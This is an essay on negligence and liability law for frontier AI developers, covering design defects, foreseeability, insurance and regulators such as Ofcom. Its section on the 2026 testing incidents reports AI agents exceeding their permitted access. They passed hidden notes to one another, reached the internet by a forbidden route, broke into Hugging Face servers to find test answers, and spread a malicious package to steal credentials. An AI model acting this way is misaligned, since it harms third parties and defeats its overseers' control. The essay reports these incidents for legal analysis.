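| Training the model at all | The decision to go ahead | No |

KOSA's own definition is much narrower, covering only features that increase minors' use of a platform. Memory would probably qualify, but a classifier that stops people from asking about nerve agents would not.

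Tool access is the clearest example of a design choice that makes a capability more dangerous. A model that can explain how laboratories order DNA provides information. If a company connects that model to an ordering system and lets it place orders without approval, the model can order DNA for a stranger. The model's capability is the same, but the company has made it easier to use for harm.

Refusal training is less clearly a design feature, but it should count as one because the developer decides how much of it to do, tests the results and can improve them. A model trained on examples of requests that it should decline may still refuse a nurse's question about insulin and answer a poisoner who pretends to be writing a novel. The developer does not choose those mistakes individually, but courts treat a tyre's rubber compound as part of its design even though the manufacturer does not choose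 each blowout.

Releasing a model's weights does not change the model, so it is awkward to call the release a design defect. But the developer loses control over most of the other safeguards, because anyone with a copy can leave out the classifier, connect new tools and train away the refusals. The closest comparison is a manufacturer's decision about whom to sell to. New York's highest court declined to impose a duty over that kind of decision in *Hamilton v. Beretta*, but the gun makers had at least some control over their first buyers, whereas a developer that publishes weights has none.

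The decision to train a model at all fails the test because there is no other version of the product to compare. Narrower training decisions can pass. For instance, a developer can leave research on making viruses more transmissible out of the training data and still have a general-purpose model.

### A safer design for a model that can help make a pathogen

Wardlaw described negligent design as a question of whether a product's foreseeable harm outweighs its utility. A frontier model judged as a whole would nearly always pass that test, for the same reason that a stepladder without its brace would pass the FRONTIER Act's standard. The alternative-design test is more demanding because it compares the model with a slightly safer version of itself.

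Suppose a man uses a company's chatbot to solve a problem that had stopped him from growing a dangerous virus. He causes an outbreak, and the victims' families sue over the chatbot's design. In many states, the families would have to propose a reasonable alternative design and show that it would have prevented or reduced the harm at an acceptable cost. They could not simply argue that the company should not have had a model at all, just as a plaintiff cannot prove a convertible defective by proposing a saloon car.

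They might propose a classifier that blocks 95% of dangerous requests, costs $40 million a year and wrongly refuses one in every thousand harmless biology questions. If users ask 200 million such questions a year, the classifier would refuse 200,000 of them by mistake. That is a nuisance for students and researchers, but a small one compared with an epidemic. Causation is the harder part. If the man needed only one answer and rephrased his request 40 times, and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability that the classifier would have stopped every attempt is

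0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

He would probably have succeeded anyway, so the families would lose on this point.

The families would do better to propose a design that also closes an account after three blocked requests. With only three attempts, the chance of stopping the attacker would rise to 0.95³, or about 86%. But if he could open five accounts, he would have 15 attempts and the chance would fall to 46%, so the families would also need to argue for identity checks. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal and a company can watch for repeated tries, so a court would want test results instead of this arithmetic. The example shows why the alternative design has to be a whole system of safeguards. The developer could build all of it without removing any knowledge from the model.

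Filtering the training data would change the model itself. The families could argue that a model trained without the most dangerous papers would have lacked the knowledge to help. To prove it, their experts might have to train such a model, perhaps for $200 million, or extrapolate from smaller ones. The company could reply that a filtered model would be worse at vaccine research and is a different product. That reply would be weaker against a proposal to offer the filtered model to the public and the full one to vetted laboratories.

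The consumer-expectations test would help the families less. Ordinary people have a fair idea of how safe a stepladder should be, but few have a settled expectation of how much information about viruses a chatbot should be able to provide.

Some designs are so dangerous and so useless that claimants need not propose a safer alternative. The standard example is a toy gun that fires hard pellets. Barnes & Thornburg note that Blackburn's draft would apply this exception to AI systems whose design is "manifestly unreasonable". The exception might cover a model trained only to design new toxins and offered to anyone, but it would hardly cover a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users, however dangerous the assistant was when misused.

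### When the safeguards come off

When people use a model through the company's own service, most safeguards are design choices, and the doctrine from the platform cases carries over fairly well. Without deciding whether the underlying capability was a defect, a court can examine what the company tested, which safeguards it rejected and what its competitors used. The copyright argument in *Raine* would work just as well for biology. A company that can reliably block song lyrics will have trouble explaining why it did not try as hard to block dangerous information about smallpox.

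The objection is that the safeguards only control access to the hazard. Removing autoplay from an app removes the harm it caused, but adding a classifier to a model leaves its dangerous knowledge in place, where anyone who steals the weights or gets past the screening can use it. The company's staff may also work with versions that have no refusal training, for example to test the model's most dangerous capabilities.

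Courts have dealt with removable safeguards on machines before. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a teenage worker injured his hand in a moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, because the employer had substantially altered a machine that was safe when it left the factory. But in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), in which a supermarket had taken the guard off a meat grinder, the same court ruled that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard.

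If courts applied *Robinson* to AI, a developer that published a well-guarded model could escape liability for its design once someone else had trained the refusals away. That would be a poor result if the developer knew people could do this in an afternoon. A warning would not help much either, since people who remove a model's refusals do so deliberately, unlike the worker at the meat grinder, who wants to avoid injury. The better comparison may be a machine that runs just as well without its guard and could have been designed otherwise. For published weights, the relevant design choice would then be the training data, where safeguards are hardest for a downloader to undo.

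## Foreseeing a harm that has never happened

Victims have to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm, whichever design choice they blame. Families suing over eating disorders or self-harm can point to many earlier cases, but the victims of an epidemic that began with a chatbot's advice could not, because nobody has yet traced an epidemic to an AI model. If courts treated a harm as foreseeable only after it had happened once, negligence law would give developers no reason to prevent the first catastrophe.

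### The kind of harm, not its details

Foreseeability concerns the general kind of harm, so a claimant does not have to show that anyone could have predicted how it would happen or how bad it would be.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy was exploring it when a lamp fell in and caused an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody would have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the Post Office liable because anyone could foresee that a child might burn himself on a lamp.

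American judges take a similar view of a harm's size. In January 1959 a badly moored ship broke loose on the Buffalo River, hit another ship, and drifted with it into a drawbridge. The bridge collapsed, and the wreckage and ice dammed the river and flooded property for miles upstream. In *Kinsman Transit* (1964), a federal appeals court held those responsible liable for the flood, although nobody had predicted it. The court reasoned that a loose ship on a crowded river was an obvious danger and that the damage came from the same physical forces that made it dangerous.

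Two rulings on a fire in Sydney Harbour show the limits of the duty to foresee harm. The crew of the *Wagon Mound* had spilled furnace oil, and sparks from welding on a nearby wharf set it alight. In 1961 the Privy Council, then Australia's final court of appeal, held that the ship's operators did not have to pay for the damage to the wharf, because the trial judge had found that nobody could reasonably have known the oil would burn on water. In 1966, in a suit over two other ships damaged by the same fire, the evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have seen a slight risk of fire. The judges held the operators liable because a reasonable person does not ignore even a small risk of serious damage if he can remove it easily and at no expense. The second ruling suits frontier AI better than most negligence cases do, because it deals with a harm that was both unlikely and severe.

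The doctrine leaves courts to decide how broadly to describe the harm. If the claimant only has to show that someone could foreseeably misuse the model, any injury is foreseeable, but if the claimant has to show that the particular virus and city were foreseeable, none is. A sensible description is about as specific as the one a developer uses when choosing its precautions. The safeguards against help with smallpox and with anthrax are largely the same, so "help with a biological weapon" seems about right.

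### What platforms could know about minors

A social media company can learn of harm to its young users from individual cases and from its own research. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, the families said earlier crashes had put Snap on notice. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published leaked slides in which Facebook staff had concluded that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, but in saying so it conceded that it had studied the risk and found evidence of harm.

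Research on whether social media harms adolescents is disputed, and two American reviews from 2023 reached different conclusions. The Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, warned that adolescents who spend more than three hours a day on social media face about double the risk of symptoms such as depression and anxiety, and said that nobody could yet conclude the platforms were safe enough for children. A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine decided that the studies did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population. Most of the studies measure use and mood at about the same time, so it is hard to tell from them whether heavy use makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use the apps more.

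This dispute matters less for foreseeability than for causation. Even if the average effect is close to zero, a minority may suffer serious harm, and a platform's own records may identify that minority. A platform can also foresee a harm that scientists have not yet proved. It has data from millions of teenagers, so it can at least estimate how many in every thousand show signs of compulsive use. A court could use that estimate as P in Hand's formula. No comparable data exist for AI-assisted attacks with mass casualties.

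### The argument that negligence fails

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. As Krook summarises his view, a learning machine acts in ways its manufacturer cannot predict or control, so society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do. Applied to catastrophes, the argument runs as follows:

1. No AI model has caused a catastrophe, so developers have no past cases to learn from.
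2. A reasonable developer cannot foresee a harm that has no past cases.
3. Even a developer that foresaw it would not know of a precaution that reliably prevents it.
4. If the catastrophe came about through a user's crime, the user caused it and the developer did not.

If all four were true, nobody could win a negligence suit over the first catastrophe.

The argument is weakest where it infers that a harm could not have been foreseen because it has never happened. Engineers routinely guard against failures that have not occurred, and liability in *Hughes* did not depend on proof that a lamp had burned a child in a manhole before. Frontier developers also test whether their models help with weapons and cyberattacks, so they have already thought of those dangers.

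Developers' published documents also name the harms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempted misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations and biological misuse. SB 53 will add to these documents because it requires large developers to publish frameworks for assessing catastrophic risks. A developer that has published such a framework would struggle to convince a court that it had never considered those risks.

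A developer could argue that listing a hazard is not the same as expecting it, and that careful firms should be free to record remote possibilities. That is a fair point about probability, but under the second *Wagon Mound* ruling even a slight risk is enough to require a precaution that is easy to take. The argument therefore helps a developer only when the precaution is difficult or expensive.

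### The 2026 testing incidents

In the summer of 2026, several companies found that models had attacked outside systems on their own initiative. Before then, a developer could have argued that this danger was hypothetical.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account of the incident. During training runs in May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving one another notes in a tool for storing software packages, and they found a way to reach the internet through it. In July, during a test of hacking skills, agents stuck on very hard tasks broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, looking for answers. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios'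 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The dates matter most for foreseeability, because by July OpenAI had seen milder forms of the same behaviour at least twice. One of its teams noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June staff traced a monitoring alert to the agents and decided that the test could continue. OpenAI says that the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant the notes were. A court might not accept that as an excuse, because judges generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge.

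Anthropic's models, by contrast, did not have to break out. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured environment had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to an operational failure, but in September it also blamed recklessness and biased reasoning by the models. It had described milder forms of both in earlier publications, including a model that searched for users' credentials, but its testing before release had not led it to expect anything this severe.

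Under *Kinsman*, it is a weak defence for a developer to say that the earlier behaviour was mild and the later harm severe. A better defence is that the earlier behaviour was of a different kind. Another of the precedents Anthropic cites is a model that justified price-fixing in a simulated business, and a break-in would be hard to foresee from that without hindsight. The credential search is much closer in kind to a break-in.

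Axios reported that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed in August. Testers had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and stealing credentials is less serious than shutting down a hospital's power. But OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot" for the world. After July 2026, no frontier developer could plausibly say that nobody had imagined a model leaving its test environment and attacking strangers, so the next victim will find it easier to prove foreseeability than Hugging Face would.

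### Whether any precaution was available

The incidents also bear on the claim that nobody knows what precautions to take. Anthropic listed several precautions that might have prevented its own incidents: checking every route to the internet before the tests began, watching the logs in real time, and telling the models which systems were in scope. None of these requires a scientific breakthrough, so the burden of taking precautions, which is B in Hand's formula, was small.

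The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law cannot apply to dangers that emerge from training in ways no one understands, because a court has no omitted precaution to point to. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that developing or releasing a model despite a substantial risk that nobody can control may itself be careless. By contrast, a claimant alleging defective design usually has to propose a safer version of the same product. Ramakrishnan concedes that judges sometimes dismiss claims that an activity is itself careless, because they feel ill equipped to decide whether a whole activity should go ahead or prefer to follow social norms. Those norms let people drive for pleasure despite the risk to pedestrians, but he sees no similar norm in favour of releasing a system whose dangers its maker cannot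 predict.

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, also questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm third parties. Reasonable care does not eliminate the risk of driving either, so some victims of careful drivers go without compensation, as would some victims of careful developers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how large the remaining risk is.

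Proving carelessness is a separate problem. The evidence is inside the company, and the experts who could interpret it often have ties to the industry. Ramakrishnan proposes that a model's conduct should sometimes be enough to get a case to a jury, for example if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. Similarly, Lior says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software.

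### When a criminal comes in between

A defendant is not usually liable for a harm if its real cause was a later event that nobody could have expected, and courts have often treated deliberate crimes as such events. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, makes an exception when the likelihood of the crime is one of the reasons the defendant's conduct was careless. For example, a locksmith who gives a customer's keys to a stranger can still be liable if the stranger burgles the customer's home.

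Two rulings on terrorism show that foreseeability depends heavily on the facts. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued the maker of the ammonium nitrate fertiliser that they believed the bombers had used. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court ruled for the company. It reasoned that the crime was not foreseeable because few people could build such a complicated bomb. In 2003 a federal judge, Alvin Hellerstein, let families of people killed on the ground on 11 September 2001 sue airlines and airport security firms. No hijacker had flown an airliner into a skyscraper before, but he held that a crash was a foreseeable result of letting hijackers on board, which passenger screening exists to prevent. The suits over deaths were settled, so no jury tested his reasoning.

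The 2003 ruling is the closer match for a developer that screens requests for help with biological weapons, because misuse is the risk the developer's safeguards are meant to prevent. The fertiliser case might even help claimants. The court relied on the fact that few people had the necessary skill, and developers run biology tests partly to find out whether their models increase that number. If the tests showed that novices could succeed with a model's help, its developer could not use the reasoning that protected the fertiliser company. A developer whose model gave an expert only slight help would still have a good defence.

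### A $100 billion loss

None of the four premises holds up well, but proving a harm was foreseeable does not settle how much a developer had to spend to prevent it. Suppose a model could contribute to a disaster costing $100 billion. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $10 million, and under Hand's formula the developer must take a precaution that would remove the risk for less than that. But competent experts might put the probability anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100.

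| Probability of a $100 billion loss | Expected loss to society | Expected liability of a firm with $10 billion to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $100 million |

The highest estimate of the expected loss is 10,000 times the lowest, but the formula still gives a clear answer in some cases. Checking that a test environment has no route to the internet might cost $50,000. If the check removed the risk, a firm that skipped it would be careless under every estimate in the table. The formula would not require a $2 billion precaution under any of them.

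The hard cases lie in between. A firm should buy a $50 million safeguard if the probability is above 1 in 2,000, but a jury could not determine from past disasters whether it is. The jury would have to rely on test results, near misses and what competitors did. Evidence that a rival had paid for the safeguard would probably help a claimant more than any expert's estimate of the probability, as in *The T.J. Hooper*.

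### What a firm can lose

The table's last column shows a different weakness. A firm with $10 billion cannot pay more than $10 billion, however large the damage, so if the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, it faces only $1 million of expected liability for an expected cost of $10 million. Reasonable care would require a $3 million precaution that removed the risk, but a firm that considered only its legal exposure would skip it. Weil treats this as the central problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, because he thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate.

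Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles the problem better than strict liability does. A strictly liable firm loses everything in a disaster whether it was careful or not. Under negligence a careful firm may owe nothing, which also gives its lawyers an argument for safety spending that they can take to the executives. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, a possible loss of $200 billion, and three safety regimes to choose from. On his figures, the firm's total cost, meaning its safety spending plus its expected liability, works out like this:

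| Safety regime | Spending | Remaining risk | Total under strict liability | Total under negligence if the advanced regime is enough | Total under negligence if only the comprehensive regime is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

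Under strict liability, the firm would choose the basic regime. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced one, as Ramakrishnan expects, but only if the court accepted that as reasonable care. Under Hand's formula, reasonable care would require the comprehensive regime, because moving up from the advanced one costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. If the court applied that standard, the firm would do best to choose the basic regime and risk bankruptcy. So negligence only partly solves the insolvency problem.

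Ramakrishnan also worries about the period after a disaster, while the lawsuits are pending. A developer that expects to go bankrupt has little more to lose, so it might take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### The incentive not to look

Foreseeability depends partly on what a defendant knew, so a company that investigates a danger also creates evidence for anyone who later sues. This applies to a platform studying teenagers' sleep and to a laboratory testing a model's knowledge of viruses. Ramakrishnan thinks this is worse for frontier AI because the rest of society depends on a few companies to discover the risks at all.

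In response to the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins. The two victims it had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the break-ins. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A cautious lawyer might have advised against both reviews. Anthropic went ahead anyway, so liability is clearly not the only influence on developers. But attorneys general had already begun to take an interest in such incidents. More than a dozen asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's issued a subpoena.

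Foreseeability covers what a reasonable developer would have found out, so a company cannot avoid responsibility by refusing to run tests that its competitors run. But it doesn't cover harms that could only be found with tests nobody has invented yet. Kierans and colleagues describe a parallel in Japan's nuclear industry, where researchers found that "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge let safety problems persist before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, despite formal compliance procedures.

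Ramakrishnan suggests legislatures could increase damages if a developer failed to look for the harm or to hire independent evaluators, and could make directors personally liable in the worst cases. He doubts this would be enough. In 2024 he thought detailed regulation might be premature, but he now wants the law to require developers to investigate risks under independent supervision.

### Weil's proposals

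Weil is more hopeful about lawsuits, provided the rules change. His main proposals in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) are strict liability, punitive damages for near misses, and compulsory insurance. After this year's incidents, he argued for reform again in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

Strict liability would make foresight of a particular danger much less important. While SB 1047 was before the legislature, Weil (2024) objected in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* that a developer could escape liability by reasonably but mistakenly concluding that its model was safe. He wanted developers to be liable even if nobody could prove that a dangerous capability was foreseeable. They would then have a reason to invent new safeguards, whereas reasonable care requires only those that others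 could identify. He would rely on the existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which still requires a foreseeable and highly significant risk that remains even when everyone takes care. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* recommends the same approach.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts have usually applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and that it excludes activities in common use, which may soon include using powerful models. He also thinks strict liability would suppress useful work. If a user asks for code that could help defend or attack a network, a strictly liable developer would have to pay for an attack but would gain little from the defence, so it has reason to refuse. Weil answers that governments should subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that any agency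 could target subsidies precisely enough to change the response to a single request. He seems right about this, though the objection is weaker for a capability with few legitimate users, such as designing new pathogens.

The second proposal is meant to get round insolvency by charging developers for the risk of disasters that did not happen, while they still have the money to pay. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives 100 people into taking part. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. If the jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is $2 billion, and each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

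American law makes it difficult to use punitive damages as Weil proposes. He acknowledges that they usually require malice or recklessness. In his example, punitive damages are 200 times compensatory damages, but the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. In 2007 it added that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people who are not parties to the case, and nearly all the harm in Weil's calculation would fall on such people. He suggests that legislatures could make the change if courts did not, but the same constitutional limits bind legislatures. A penalty payable to the state might be more likely to be upheld.

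The calculation would also bring back the problem of the $100 billion loss. Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI and a jury had to estimate the chance that the July break-in would have become a $100 billion disaster. Depending on the estimate, the punitive award could be $100,000 or $1 billion. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes it later and with more information, because the system has already failed once. This comparison is persuasive, but a regulator can correct a bad estimate the next year, while a defendant that has paid $1 billion cannot easily get it back.

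Weil concedes that the scheme depends on near misses occurring before a catastrophe. This year's incidents suggest that some will. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also accepted that companies might learn to eliminate near misses without much reducing the underlying danger. He would therefore give heavy weight to how closely the two are correlated, so that firms gain most from fixes that reduce both, but a jury would find that correlation hard to measure.

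Compulsory insurance would increase the amount available to victims. If the firm with $10 billion also had a $20 billion policy, the expected payout at a probability of 1 in 10,000 would rise from $1 million to $3 million, still less than a third of the expected loss. The insurer's caution might be a larger benefit, since a developer could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up the money instead. Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and there are no such records for AI catastrophes. Under Weil's scheme, that lack of data would slow deployment, which he would consider an advantage, though it would also delay developers whose models are safe. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* warns more generally that tort liability could bring the dynamism of the software industry to a "dramatic halt".

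In nuclear power, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American operators to carry insurance and caps their liability for an accident. Kierans and colleagues think that a similar cap could encourage AI companies to accept certification of their safety practices. Weil rejects the comparison because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable model safe. He therefore wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. A cap would also reduce what a developer stands to lose, which is already too little for the largest disasters.

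## Enforcing a duty before harm occurs

Punitive damages for near misses would penalize a developer before a catastrophe, but only after a smaller accident had hurt someone. An ordinary negligence suit also requires an injury, and a suit filed after a catastrophe comes too late for the people killed. A legislature can avoid this problem by making inadequate precautions a breach of duty even if no one has been hurt. An official then has to prove a risk instead of an injury, and some risks are much easier to prove than others.

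### The Health and Safety at Work Act

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, on which Woods and Perrin modelled their duty for platforms, makes it a crime for employers to breach their safety duties, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Section 2 protects an employer's workers. Section 3 requires employers to run their businesses, so far as is reasonably practicable, without exposing other people to health or safety risks.

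The Science Museum in London was prosecuted under section 3 after inspectors found the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease in one of its cooling systems. The museum argued that the prosecution had to prove that bacteria had escaped to where passers-by could breathe them in. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 1993. The Act refers to risks, and a risk is a possibility of danger, so the prosecution only had to prove that the bacteria might have escaped.

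The prosecution must prove that people were at risk. Under section 40 the employer must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This reverses the usual burden in a criminal trial, but an employer knows its own machines, costs and alternatives far better than an inspector does.

"Reasonably practicable" is also stricter than Hand's formula. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under Hand's formula, a firm can leave out a £15 million precaution that would prevent £10 million of expected harm, but a British employer would probably have to take it.

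The House of Lords held in *R v Chargot* (2008) that the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 does not cover trivial or fanciful risks. A developer charged over a model's knowledge of viruses would no doubt argue that the risk was fanciful, and the prosecution would need test results to rebut that argument.

An inspector who believes that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can also stop the work at once, without a trial, by issuing a prohibition notice. The employer can appeal to a tribunal, but the work normally stays stopped in the meantime.

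Read literally, section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 already covers an AI laboratory in London, because the laboratory is an employer and its work could endanger the public. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the Act, does not appear to have tried to apply the section to an AI laboratory, and its inspectors know much more about physical workplace hazards than about language models.

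### What Ofcom has enforced

Ofcom can fine a provider without proving an injury. If a pornography site has no age check, for example, the regulator does not have to find a child who saw anything. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026).

By 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines totalling more than £7 million on 11 providers. Only two providers had paid, and their fines came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. These figures come from *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to the House of Lords inquiry. In March, Antoniou had noted that Ofcom declined to disclose whether companies were paying (*Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement*, 2026). Ofcom's published accounts cover the online safety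 penalties it received in the year to March 2026, but in August it refused on confidentiality grounds to say how much overseas companies had paid, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026). At the end of November it fined four more pornography companies (Ferguson, *Ofcom issues a further £875,000 of fines to four porn companies*, 2026).

Most of the money Ofcom has levied in fines relates to age checks. In December 2025 it fined AVS Group, which runs 18 adult sites, £1 million for not having robust age checks. In February 2026 it fined 8579 LLC £1.35 million. In May it fined Youngtek Solutions £500,000 for missing age checks and £100,000 for not answering a formal request for information. It fined another provider £600,000 over age checks in July, and one £700,000 in September.

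Ofcom has rarely fined a provider separately for a missing risk assessment, but it did so with the message board 4chan. *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026) puts that fine at £50,000, a ninth of the fine over age checks. In the other case involving a risk assessment, Ofcom fined the provider of a suicide forum £950,000 for breaching several duties together, according to 11KBW's *Jamie Susskind, Raphael Hogarth and Rita Dias advise Ofcom on enforcement*. These are two of seven cases that together account for about £5.9 million in fines.

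| Reason for the fine | Providers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No adequate age checks | 6 | £4.6 million |
| Late or missing answers to information requests | 5 | £260,000 |
| No assessment of the risk from illegal content | 1 | £50,000 |
| Terms of service that omitted required information | 1 | £20,000 |
| Several duties together, including risk assessment | 1 | £950,000 |

An official can confirm that a website has no age check by opening it, and an unanswered letter is just as easy to prove, but a weak risk assessment is much harder to prove. According to *Online Safety Regulation* (Hishon, Rennie and colleagues, 2026), a provider has to give each of 17 kinds of priority illegal content a risk level, such as low or medium, at least once a year. To prove that an assessment was unsuitable, Ofcom might have to persuade a tribunal that a risk rated low should have been rated medium.

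The suicide forum case is also a poor example of enforcement before harm, because several coroners had already cited the forum in reports on deaths. Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* describes preparations to ask a court for measures that could include blocking the site if the provider did not comply.

Ofcom has often preferred to negotiate with larger companies. Ofcom's *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* (2026) explains that Snap submitted an assessment that Ofcom considered an inaccurate account of the risks on its service. Ofcom had grounds for enforcement, but it gave Snap a final chance to respond to its concerns instead of opening a formal investigation. This may well have been quicker, but it gave other companies no public ruling on how good an assessment has to be.

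Informal pressure has also worked on some smaller sites. Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026) reports that two sites showing graphic violence introduced age checks after its staff contacted them, and seven other harmful sites blocked British users. Ofcom investigated more than 100 platforms in the Act's first 18 months. The larger cases include investigations opened in September 2026 into TikTok and Aylo, the company behind Pornhub.

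The unpaid fines are a poor guide to how enforcement would work against frontier AI developers. Much of Ofcom's early work targeted small, risky services, most of them overseas, and some had set up in places where owners are hard to trace. Griffiths expects larger firms to pay, and most of them have British assets that a court could seize. Ofcom's emphasis on age checks is a better guide, because a regulator with a broad duty to enforce, a limited budget and a need to win its cases will tend to start with obvious breaches.

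### What officials could do under KOSA

Under KOSA's 2025 text, a violation would count as breaking a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule against unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC could demand a platform's internal documents, ask a federal court to order changes to a feature, and seek civil penalties, which can exceed $50,000 per violation.

Only the FTC could enforce the duty of care. State attorneys general could sue for court orders and compensation on behalf of their residents, but only over the bill's specific requirements for safeguards, disclosures and reports. An earlier version let the states enforce the duty of care too, but the sponsors removed that power in 2024 after critics warned that some states would use it against material for gay and transgender teenagers.

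In the example of the 14-year-old whom autoplay keeps awake, the FTC could bring the main case under KOSA without proving that she or any other named child had been harmed. It would still have to show that autoplay contributes to compulsive use, and the most obvious evidence would be the company's records of teenagers who are already losing sleep. KOSA would therefore let officials act before a particular child is harmed, but in practice they could rarely act until some children had been.

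A clause that relies on records of past harm is a reasonable compromise when the harm happens to thousands of people a year. Before the first disaster, an official applying the same clause in a frontier AI law would have no such records and would have to argue from tests, near misses and expert opinion.

### The penalty clause in SB 1047

Until August 2024, California's SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek penalties for inadequate precautions alone. The last round of amendments changed this at Anthropic's request. Brookings called this change the most significant amendment to the bill and wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. Some news coverage similarly described developers as liable only for mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

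The final text does not go that far. Its enforcement section lets the Attorney General bring a civil action for any violation of the bill's rules, then lists what the state can recover. The condition about harm applies to only one item on that list, the civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of training. Court orders are listed separately, without that condition.

The penalty clause also requires much less than a critical harm. Death or injury to one person is enough, as is property damage, theft, or a violation that "constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety".

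Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing to train a model, so its maximum penalty for a first violation is $20 million. If it skips the tests in its own protocol and nothing happens, it probably owes no penalty, but the Attorney General could still ask a court to order the tests. If it leaves the model on a badly protected server and thieves copy it, the company could owe the full $20 million even if the thieves never use it. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably also qualify for a penalty if the state could show that a violation of the bill caused it.

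The wording on imminent risk is less clear. If "imminent" describes only the risk, any threat to public safety would be enough for a penalty, and releasing a model with weak safeguards might qualify. A court would more likely apply "imminent" to "threat" as well, because the condition would otherwise exclude very little. On that reading, Brookings was right about the practical effect. Under the bill, a developer would have had much less reason to fear a lawsuit over careless testing, since the worst likely result was an order to test properly.

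In a July 2024 letter to Scott Wiener, Anthropic argued that AI safety was too new for penalties before any harm, though they might suit a mature industry with known best practices. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It also argued that the state might be wrong about which precautions work, and that companies would then spend their effort on complying instead of experimenting. Anthropic preferred to hold developers responsible for catastrophes that occurred, with the quality of their safety plans affecting how much blame they deserved.

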